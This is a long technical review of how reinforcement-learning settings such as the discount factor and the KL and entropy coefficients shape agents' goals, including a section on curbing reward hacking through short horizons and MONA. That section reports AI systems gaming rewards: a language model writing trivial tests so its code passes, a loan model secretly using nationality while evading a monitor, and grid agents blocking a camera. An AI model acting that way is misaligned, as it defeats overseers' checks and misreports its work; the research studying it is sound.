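The learning rate remains a solver setting, because both buttons are optimal under the objective. When several policies are equally or almost equally good, the solver settings can determine which one the agent follows. This could also happen in Pong, where there are many ways to win by 18 points.

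*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (October 2026) gives some evidence that solver settings affect more than the score on the current task. It trains agents on a series of tasks and measures how well they learn each one and how much of their return they keep after training on the next. Making fewer PPO updates delayed the loss of the ability to learn on tasks where agents suffered from it, but did not reduce forgetting. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, an agent with an eighth of the usual updates also learned less. However, these agents didn't all score alike, and the comparison covers what they could still do later, not their style of play.

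Any test of the learning rate also needs to measure how much agents differ when only the random seed changes, because agents trained with identical settings can differ. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) warn in their survey of automatic tuning, *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, that results vary widely between runs and that even a perfect setup occasionally fails completely. A difference between agents trained at two learning rates can be attributed to the learning rate only if it is larger than the difference between seeds. Heinrich and Frosio's claim may be right for their four games, but they don't provide the data to check it.

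### What the tuner should score

A tuner compares runs by an outer score. The survey by Parker-Holder and colleagues describes tuning as two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent, searching for the parameters θ* that maximise the return J(θ; ζ), where ζ stands for the settings. The outer loop searches for the settings that maximise the outer score f(ζ, θ*). According to the survey, the most common choice for f is the inner return.

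This choice is safe when ζ contains only solver settings. If ζ includes γ and the inner return is discounted, the tuner measures runs with different γ on different scales. In a task that never ends and gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, the discounted return is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the tuner picks 0.99. If the reward is −1 at every step, the returns are −10 and −100, and the tuner picks 0.9. γ makes no difference to the agent's behaviour in either case.

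Dividing each return by its effective horizon, which turns both 10 and 100 into 1, solves the problem only if the rewards stay the same over time. If the first reward is 2 and all later ones are 1, the rescaled return is 2 − γ, so the tuner selects the lower γ. If the first reward is 0 instead, the rescaled return is γ, so the tuner selects the higher one. The tuner still selects the γ that puts the most weight on the part of the episode with the highest rewards.

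The remedy that works is to compare trials by a score that does not include the tuned γ, such as the undiscounted total reward. HyperTrick compared workers by their game scores, so its choice of γ did not have this fault. *2048* (2025), a study of agents for the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, draws γ from 0.90 to 0.999 and ranks trials by the largest tile reached, averaged over the last 50 episodes.

γ can also get into the outer score less visibly. *QF-Tuner* (2025) tunes the learning rate and the discount factor of Q-learning together. Its outer score doubles the reward, subtracts the temporal-difference error and divides by the learning time. The temporal-difference error is the bracket in the Q-learning update, which contains γ and Q-values that depend on it. Two agents that behave identically can therefore receive different scores because of their discount factors.

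A tuner's budget can bias the choice of γ even when the outer score is fixed. Each trial in *2048* lasts 500 episodes, and the winning settings then go into a longer run. Low discount factors often do better when data is scarce, so short trials may favour a γ that is too low for the full run. HyperTrick's early stopping carries a similar risk, because agents with a high γ are harder to train, according to Heinrich and Frosio. Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) note more generally in *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that ranking settings by early performance may not give their order by final performance.

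A fixed outer score also can't distinguish between behaviours that earn the same score. In Pong, an agent gets the same points whether it wins them by waiting or by attacking. Anyone who cares about the difference has to add it to the score or look at the agents before choosing one.

The metric used to select agents can change how the selected agent behaves. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) uses a reward that the agent learns from at every step and a separate task metric that scores the whole episode, such as the distance travelled. The tuner adjusts the weights of the terms in the reward and keeps the agent that does best on the task metric. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the agent selected by the standard return jumped and fell over in a loop, while the one selected by the height reached rose steadily to just above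 kneeling.

Faust and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that tuned learning settings, including the learning rate and γ. On the hardest task, a running humanoid trained with the algorithm SAC, tuning the reward scored 489% better than the baseline on the task metric. The baseline tuned γ together with the learning rate, but all its runs were at least scored on the same scale, using the task metric.

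### Adjusting γ by gradient during training

HyperTrick keeps γ fixed within each run. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, instead change it continually while a single agent learns. Their method alternates between two batches of experience. On the first, the agent makes an ordinary update to its parameters θ, using the current γ:

θ′ = θ + U(θ, γ)

On the second batch, the method estimates how good the new parameters are. For this it uses a return S with its own discount factor γ′, which stays fixed. The chain rule then shows how γ affected the result:

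dS/dγ = (dS/dθ′) · (dθ′/dγ)

The factor dθ′/dγ measures how the update would have changed if γ had been slightly higher, and dS/dθ′ indicates whether that change would have increased S. The method then moves γ a small step in the direction that increases S, and the cycle repeats. In the Atari experiments, the calculation included only the effect of γ on the latest update, not on earlier ones.

The choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps shows what the two discount factors do. Let p be the probability that the agent goes for the late reward. A policy-gradient update changes the agent's preference for the late reward by an amount proportional to

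p(1−p)(2γ⁵ − 1)

A higher γ always makes this amount larger. Whether larger is better depends only on whether γ′ is above the threshold of 0.871.

Suppose γ starts at 0.8 and γ′ is 0.9. At first the agent learns to take the early reward, while the method raises γ. Once γ passes 0.871, the agent starts learning to skip that reward. γ keeps rising past 0.9 towards 1, because a higher γ makes each update in the right direction larger. If γ′ were 0.8, γ would fall instead, wherever it started.

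In this example, the outer discount γ′ defines the objective, and γ acts somewhat like a learning rate. The value γ reaches is weak evidence of how far ahead the agent should look. The starting value of γ can still matter in practice, because all updates shrink as p approaches 0 or 1. An agent that is almost certain to take the early reward by the time γ passes 0.871 may need a very long time to change.

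Xu and colleagues give an example in which a low γ serves only to reduce noise. An agent has to predict the total reward along a chain of ten steps, where a reward of 0.1 alternates with a random reward that averages zero. The method learned a separate γ for each state, high where the reward was informative and low where it was noise, even though the target was the undiscounted total (γ′ = 1).

They then tested the method on 57 Atari games by adding it to an existing agent, IMPALA. The table shows the median score over all games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. Episodes began either at points from human games or after a random number of idle moves. The setting λ controls how much the agent relies on real rewards rather than on its own estimates.

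| What the method adjusted | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ only | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ only | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

The numbers 0.99 and 0.995 are the fixed γ in the first two rows and the outer discount γ′ in the other two. Adjusting γ helped in all four columns, whereas adjusting λ alone made little difference and lowered the score with idle starts.

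In the first row, raising the hand-picked γ from 0.99 to 0.995 added 67.5 percentage points with human starts, more than the 56 points that automatic adjustment then added at 0.995. Raising the fixed γ further did not help, with 0.998 giving 208.5% and 0.999 giving 114.9%.

Xu and colleagues ran this search over fixed values to find a good γ′. Their method therefore still needs someone to choose a horizon, and with human starts that choice added another 35 points. They say that γ′ should ideally represent the agent's true objective, and suggest that it could even set a longer horizon than the original problem does, but in practice they picked a value that scored well.

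The agent's value estimates also go out of date whenever γ changes. Xu and colleagues therefore gave γ to the neural network as an extra input, so that it could learn values for a range of discount factors. Without this input, the median score with human starts and γ′ = 0.995 fell from 267.9% to 183%, below that of the agent with a fixed γ.

Later work extended the approach to more settings. According to Refaei Afshar and colleagues, an agent that tuned the settings of its actor-critic loss in this way scored 364% on the same set of games, compared with 243% for an IMPALA baseline. The survey by Parker-Holder and colleagues notes that the approach depends on good starting values and can't tune settings that have no gradient, such as the choice of optimiser.

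### Populations of agents with different discount factors

Population-based training also changes settings during a run, but it needs no gradients. Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*. Many agents train in parallel, and the tuner compares their performance at regular intervals. It overwrites the parameters of the weakest agents with copies from the strongest, then gives the copies new settings. In the original version, the new settings are random variations of the old ones. A later version chooses more promising settings using a statistical model fitted to past results, so it needs fewer agents.

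The method became known for tuning solver settings and loss weights. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) lists the learning rate, the entropy cost and the weights of auxiliary losses among the sensitive settings. The experiments used 40 agents on each of 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games, and 80 on each of four Atari games. On DeepMind Lab, the average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance, as Refaei Afshar and colleagues report. The stated goal was the expected return of a whole episode, without the discount factor γ.

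Xu and colleagues note that population-based training could also tune γ, but would multiply the computation needed by the size of the population, which was 24 for IMPALA. Their own method slowed training from about 20,000 to 13,000 steps per second.

Repeated selection would greatly amplify the effect of a badly chosen outer score. Suppose a population starts at γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The tuner lengthens or shortens each copy's horizon by 20% and compares agents by their own discounted returns. In a task with a constant reward of 1, the agent with the longest horizon scores highest in every round. After ten rounds the horizon has grown to about 620 steps, with no change in behaviour. If the tuner compared undiscounted episode returns instead, all the agents would tie.

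Even with a sound outer score, the tuner selects agents by their current performance. This favours settings that bring quick improvement, which for γ may mean low values early on. According to the survey by Parker-Holder and colleagues, Dalibard and Jaderberg addressed this in 2021 by dividing the population into groups, and got better long-term results.

The winning agent may also have trained under a series of discount factors, some of them used to train the agents it was copied from. If γ stops changing and training continues for long enough, the last value defines the goal, but if γ is still changing when training ends, no single value describes what the agent was optimising.

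### Recent tuners still treat γ like a learning rate

Several recent systems tune γ in the same search as the solver settings. *EvoRL* (2025), a software framework for combining evolution with reinforcement learning, includes population-based training that searches γ between 0.86466 and 0.99999, which correspond to effective horizons of about 7 and 100,000 steps. The same search covers the weights in the loss function and a setting that controls how the agent combines rewards with estimates. *2048* searches over γ, the learning rate and the batch size together.

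*Agent²* (2025) describes a system in which a language model designs and tunes reinforcement-learning agents. The model's instructions are to improve performance and stability. They list γ directly after the learning rate, with common values from 0.97 to 0.995, and also list the entropy coefficient. They describe γ as balancing immediate and future rewards, but don't require the model to find out how far ahead the user wants the agent to look. Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.995 extends the horizon from 33 to 200 steps.

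The overview by Refaei Afshar and colleagues includes the discount factor γ in the definition of the decision problem, and later lists it with the learning rate among the hyperparameters to optimise. It does not discuss what happens when a tuner changes part of the problem's definition.

Some studies rank the settings by how much they affect the score. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026), which trains an agent to detect attacks on computer networks, tried five values for each of several settings. The learning rate had the largest effect (0.233) on the combined score, and the discount factor had the smallest (0.067). The discount factor may also matter little to the best policy in a task like this, if the agent's verdict on one connection doesn't influence which connection comes next.

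In other tasks, a setting can have a small effect on the score but a large effect on behaviour. Heinrich and Frosio also estimated how useful each setting was for predicting scores. In Pong, the learning rate accounted for 55% of the total importance and γ for 31%, yet they attributed the different styles of play to γ.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* and *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both study agents that control a genetic algorithm on OneMax, and both examine γ separately. The second compares γ = 0.99, 0.9998 and 1 for agents trained with a relative of Q-learning, because in this task too low a discount factor would make the agent underestimate rewards far in the future. It uses only 0.99 for PPO, because γ had mattered less for PPO in earlier work. Both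 studies judge γ by performance, which is reasonable when the goal is to solve OneMax quickly.

A tuner could separate the two kinds of setting with little extra computation. It would search for the best solver settings at each γ, judge all the runs by the same outer score, and return the best agent for each γ instead of one agent overall. Splitting HyperTrick's 100 workers across seven discount factors would give each about 14. Its early-stopping rule would have to compare only workers with the same γ, so that it doesn't stop long-horizon agents for learning slowly. For Pong, the user could then choose between a patient agent and an attacking one with almost the same score.

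## Shortening the horizon to stop an agent exploiting its reward

A search over discount factors sometimes settles far below the usual 0.99. This can happen because data is scarce, or because the reward has a flaw that is worth exploiting only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. If a hack lowers the agent's reward at first and raises it later, a low discount factor can make the hack unattractive by shortening the agent's horizon, without any change to the reward function.

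### Agents that trace nerve fibres

This may have happened in *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*. Its agents reconstruct nerve fibres from brain scans that measure how water diffuses through tissue. An agent starts in the white matter, where the fibres run, and draws a line in steps of 0.75 mm. Each step earns a reward of up to 1, depending on how well it follows the local fibre direction and how smoothly it continues the line. The episode ends when the line leaves the white matter, bends too sharply or becomes too long. A good line connects two regions of grey matter.

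The reward does not depend on where the line ends, so an agent can earn more by drawing a longer line, even an anatomically implausible one. Théberge and colleagues, who introduced this training method in 2021 as Track-to-Learn, noted that agents may loop inside the white matter to avoid reaching the grey matter.

The later study trained about 7,400 models to find out which parts of the method matter. In the main experiment, the researchers ran nine algorithms on two artificial scans with known fibres. For each algorithm and scan, a grid search tried γ = 0.5, 0.75, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 together with other settings, and kept the combination with the largest share of lines that connected the right regions. The selected γ was 0.5 in ten of the 18 searches, 0.75 or 0.85 in five, and 0.9 or 0.95 in three. It was never 0.99. Since 0.5 was the lowest value on the grid, a lower one might have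 done better.

At γ = 0.5 the effective horizon is two steps, or 1.5 mm, although the researchers discarded any finished line shorter than 20 mm. They suggest that the short horizon helps because an agent that loops earns less while it turns round, when it isn't following the fibres, and makes up the loss only on the way back.

### When looping pays

Suppose an agent is two steps from the end of a fibre. It can finish, earning 1 on each step, for a value of 1 + γ. Or it can turn back. Turning takes ten steps that earn nothing, after which the agent earns 1 per step for 40 steps until the line reaches its maximum length. Turning back is worth

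γ¹⁰(1 + γ + … + γ³⁹) = γ¹⁰(1 − γ⁴⁰)/(1 − γ)

| γ | Finish | Turn back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.002 | finish |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.23 | finish |
| 0.85 | 1.85 | 1.31 | finish |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 3.44 | turn back |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 29.9 | turn back |

The agent switches from finishing to turning back when γ rises above about 0.87. Without discounting, turning back earns 40 and finishing earns 2, so below that threshold the agent does the intended task only because it gives little weight to most of the reward for looping.

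The threshold also depends on details that seem unrelated to the goal, such as the length of a step. If each step were twice as long, the agent would be one step from the end, turning would take five steps, and the way back would take 20. The threshold would fall to about 0.76, and an agent with γ = 0.85 would start looping.

A low γ would not deter an exploit that pays immediately, such as a bonus within easy reach of the boat in CoastRunners.

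### How far the explanation is tested

The researchers offer the looping explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not count loops. A direct test would change only γ and count how often the lines double back. Low discount factors could also have performed best because they make values easier to estimate, or because following a fibre takes little planning when the scan shows its direction at every point.

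In the 2021 study, by contrast, higher discount factors generally gave a larger share of valid connections. But that study tested no discount factor below 0.85 and compared discount factors for only one algorithm, TD3. It also used a different search method and trained for 80 to 150 episodes instead of 1,000. The two findings may be compatible, since the searches for TD3 in the later study's main experiment yielded 0.9 and 0.85. But when the lines started at the edge of the grey matter instead, they yielded 0.5 on both scans.

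Step length makes the disagreement harder to explain. On the smaller scan, the 2021 agents took steps three times as long, so the same discount factor (γ) let them look three times as far through the tissue. If agents did best when looking a particular distance ahead, the best discount factor should have been lower in the earlier study than in the later one.

Another experiment gives the hypothesis some indirect support. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the grey matter and repeated the search with their best algorithm. As the bonus increased from 1 to 10 to 100, the selected γ rose from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.95 on one scan and from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.95 on the other. This rise would be expected if the bonus made looping less attractive. In the example above, a bonus of 10 for finishing raises the threshold from 0.87 to about 0.95.

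The agent may also have needed a higher γ for the bonus to affect what it learned, because at γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps away loses 99.9% of its weight. A bonus of 10 increased the share of valid connections on both scans, but the lines covered less of the true fibres. A bonus of 100 made the agents worse.

### Replacing the agent's foresight with an overseer's

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reduce the horizon to a single step, which is equivalent to γ = 0, and bring foresight back by another route. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their target is reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action earns nothing by itself but makes a later exploit possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early action because it leads to later reward. MONA instead trains each action on

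immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule, but the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the language-model experiments, the program cuts each recorded episode into single steps, includes the approval in each step's reward and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update.

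The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Approval resembles the shaping bonuses of Ng and colleagues, except that those cancel over an episode and leave the goal unchanged. The agent ignores all later rewards, so nothing cancels the approval and the overseer's forecasts become part of the goal. If these forecasts equal the true value of what follows under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts equal the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

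### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and for code that passed its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA submitted code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA models earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether reward for the code could reinforce the choice of tests.

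In the second experiment, which involved concealment, the same model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A decision earned a reward of 1 if it matched the record and −1 otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the records so that nationality predicted every decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted 70% of them. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

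Models with ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They did much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which confirms that they were secretly using nationality. The MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their scores.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4-by-4 grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But the agent can also block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents trained with ordinary PPO blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes in 91.5% of cases, and did the intended task in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9% of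 cases. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures from data the MONA team released.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in this grid, using value iteration with a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor, so that rewards within the horizon counted in full and later ones were ignored. The longer the horizon, the more often the agent blocked the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

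With no approval, the agent again needed a longer horizon to learn the task, though it blocked the camera less than with very noisy approval. The short horizon is therefore the main safeguard against the exploit, and the approval makes up for the planning that the agent loses.

An agent might also avoid an exploit because it never discovers it. To rule this out, the researchers started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the agent unlearned the exploit and switched to the intended behaviour. The horizon is an objective setting here because it changed which behaviour training favoured, even when the agent started out using the exploit.

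### Does a short horizon only hide the fault?

One objection to shortening the horizon is that the reward is still wrong. In the fibre example, the undiscounted sum of rewards favours looping whatever γ the agent uses, and the problem returns if someone raises γ or lengthens the steps. A low γ also discounts good plans as heavily as bad ones. The objection is convincing for tractography, because the researchers know what is wrong with the reward and call for a better one. *TractOracle* (2024) adds a reward term for how anatomically plausible the line is so far. Someone still has to choose a horizon after such a change, and *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025) continues to maximise a discounted return.

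Farquhar and colleagues reply that designers can correct a reward only if they can recognise the bad behaviour. In the loan experiment, models with ordinary training scored well with the monitor while still using nationality, so designers could not have spotted the problem from the score. A short horizon removes the incentive for such a scheme without anyone having to detect it.

The reply to the worry about planning is weaker, because approval restores only the planning that the overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty learning a move like AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because they judged the harm from undetected exploits still too small to justify the loss of performance.

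MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could still have written code that looked up the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

A longer horizon does not always earn an agent more reward, and a shorter one is not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. In the same way, a short-sighted agent could happen to carry out the first half of an exploit if that half gave a large immediate reward.

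### How good the approval has to be

Using real outcomes to improve the forecasts can bring the exploit back. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. A very accurate forecaster could cause the same problem by approving an exploit because it predicts the exploit will succeed. The overseer has to judge whether the plan makes sense, not just forecast its reward.

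The experiments with perfect approval in Camera Dropbox avoid this difficulty because the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced this calculated approval with the difference between the predictions of two models trained on examples. One model predicted whether the agent would do the intended task, and the other predicted whether it would exploit the reward. In the best run, the agent never exploited the reward but did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases.

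That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that usually fails at everything gives little evidence that the approval is safe. Heath's approval also relies on a model that has learned to recognise the exploit, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise it. It remains unclear whether a learned overseer can get close to 99.9% without bringing the exploit back.

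## The entropy and KL coefficients

Engineers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually guard against a flawed reward by penalizing the model for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this training. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of that penalty, and the entropy coefficient α sets the weight of a bonus for acting randomly.

The entropy and KL coefficients, α and β, each multiply a term in the quantity that the agent maximises, and both terms remain however long the agent trains. Researchers often describe them as aids to training, which makes them sound like solver settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) lists exploration and smoother optimisation among the reasons for an entropy bonus. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists problems that the KL penalty is meant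 to reduce, such as the model forgetting old skills or over-optimising its reward.

### The two objectives and their optimum

Suppose a model receives a prompt and gives an answer y, which earns a reward R(y). With an entropy bonus, the model maximises

J_α(π) = E[R(y)] + α H(π)

With a KL penalty, it maximises

J_β(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The entropy H(π) is −Σ π(y) ln π(y). It is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and ln n if it chooses evenly among n answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the model favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

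Writing out the second objective gives

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) [R(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − β ln π(y)]

Now define a policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then R(y) + β ln π_ref(y) equals β ln π*(y) + β ln Z, so the objective becomes

J_β(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy, and the divergence from π* is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. The same steps for the entropy bonus give an optimal policy proportional to exp(R(y)/α).

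GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimal policy for an objective with both an entropy bonus (coefficient α) and a KL penalty (coefficient β). It is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(R(y)/(α+β)). The entropy bonus flattens the reference policy, and raising either coefficient weakens the influence of the reward.

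### A good answer that the reference rarely gives

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer, worth 1, with probability 0.1 and a bad answer, worth 0, with probability 0.9. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the good answer.

| Coefficient | KL penalty only | Entropy bonus only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |

At β = 1, for example, the good answer has weight 0.1 × e = 0.272 and the bad one has weight 0.9. A perfectly trained model therefore gives the good answer with probability 0.272/1.172 = 0.23, and still gives the bad one 77% of the time. Always giving the good answer would raise the expected reward by 0.9 over the reference, but the divergence from the reference would be ln 10, or about 2.3. At β = 1 the penalty is also 2.3, which exceeds the gain in reward, but at β = 0.1 it is only 0.23.

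The effect of β also depends on how good the reference policy already is. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for the β at which the optimal policy is right with a chosen probability μ, if the reference is right with probability A:

1/β = ln[μ/(1−μ)] + ln[(1−A)/A]

A target success rate of 90% requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β therefore produces different success rates on easy and hard prompts. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is right 88% of the time on a prompt that the reference gets right half the time, but only 7% of the time on one that it gets right 1% of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate and calculating β from it.

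### The scale of the rewards now matters

The reward enters the optimum only as R/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If the good answer is worth 2 instead of 1, its optimal probability at β = 1 rises from 0.23 to 0.45, the same as with the original reward at β = 0.5. Reward scale is therefore an objective setting when there is a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, although it doesn't affect which policy maximizes the plain return.

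An engineer who switches to a reward model whose scores are spread ten times as widely has to multiply β by ten to keep the same optimum. An algorithm that normalises rewards during training also changes the effective β. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the optimum unchanged in this one-step setting, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1.

### How entropy can change the top-ranked action

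In a single decision, the entropy bonus makes the agent more random but leaves the action with the highest reward the most likely. This may not hold when an action leads to further choices.

Suppose an agent can move to a state with one action, worth 1, or to a state with ten actions, each worth 0.9. Without an entropy bonus, the first state is better. A bonus with coefficient α adds α ln 10 to the second state if the agent chooses evenly among the ten actions, so that state is worth 0.9 + 2.303α, which exceeds 1 once α is above about 0.043.

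The agent also earns a bonus for randomness in its first move, so it doesn't always go to the better state. The optimal policy goes to the ten-action state 6% of the time at α = 0.02, 58% at α = 0.05, and 79% at α = 0.1. More training would only bring the agent closer to these percentages.

The result depends on how the programmer lists the actions. If the ten actions were ten names for the same button, the state would still gain 2.303α. A KL penalty can avoid this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes the identity that links the two terms:

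−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

If the reference policy chooses evenly among the ten actions, the last term is −ln 10 and cancels the entropy bonus, so the ten-action state is worth 0.9 at every β.

### What β does to the variety of a model's answers

Many prompts have several good answers, and users may want the model to keep giving all of them. Dividing the optimal probabilities of two answers removes Z, and GX-Chen and colleagues use the result to predict which answers survive:

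ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model's scores for two equally good poems could easily differ by that much.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy over 100 possible tokens with two high-reward regions. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference. The formula predicts that the favoured region switches at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the policy favoured the lower-reward region at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward region at β = 0.1.

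When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β has no effect on the ratio. If the reference gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, at any β. Lowering β makes correct answers more likely overall but doesn't change the ratio between them.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

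The objective explains only part of this result. At its optimum, the model's probabilities of giving 1 and 2 keep their original ratio, so 2 would still be less likely than 1. Runs that settled on 2 must have got there through chance or imperfect optimisation.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. It picks the good answer z that the reference gives most often, and assigns every other good answer y the reward

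R(z) + β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

For an answer 15 times rarer than z, the extra reward is 0.27 at β = 0.1 and 0.0027 at β = 0.001. In many of the runs with MARA, the policy learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

The gains were less clear on open-ended prompts. Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per prompt before training, and the same number after training with GRPO, a popular algorithm for language models. After training with MARA, it gave 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the form of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25. On a separate measure of variety in meaning, the MARA models still scored below the untrained model.

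### A very small β is different from zero

With right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, even one that repeats a single correct answer. Dymetman shows that any positive β breaks this tie. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. The filtered model therefore keeps the variety of the reference's correct answers.

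A real model may be unable to represent this ideal because it writes one token at a time, and removing exactly the wrong answers can require coordination across the whole text. Repeating a single correct answer is much easier. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in a problem with five answers, three of them correct. The first is correct 93% of the time and close to the filtered model. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. The second policy's accuracy is higher by 0.05 and its divergence from the reference is larger by about 0.78, so it scores higher on the KL-regularized objective when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

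He also trained a tiny model that generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model has no access to the first token when it generates the last. The table shows the most common sequences after training.

| β | Most common sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
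| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model would give about 49% of its probability to six correct sequences that the trained model stops producing. The same tiny model can get much closer to the filtered model when trained directly to match it, but it then makes more mistakes.

Dymetman then let the model see the first token, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly. Although the objective favoured a varied policy here, training from the reference policy at a very low β still led to collapse, because the strong early push towards correct answers made the model's policy nearly constant.

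### Does regularisation prevent collapse or cause it?

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives a probability above zero to every answer that the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the result guarantees little in practice because a probability as small as 10⁻⁴³ would satisfy it.

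*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected reward itself and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing collapse. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more. GX-Chen and colleagues instead argue that collapse follows from solving the regularised objective correctly.

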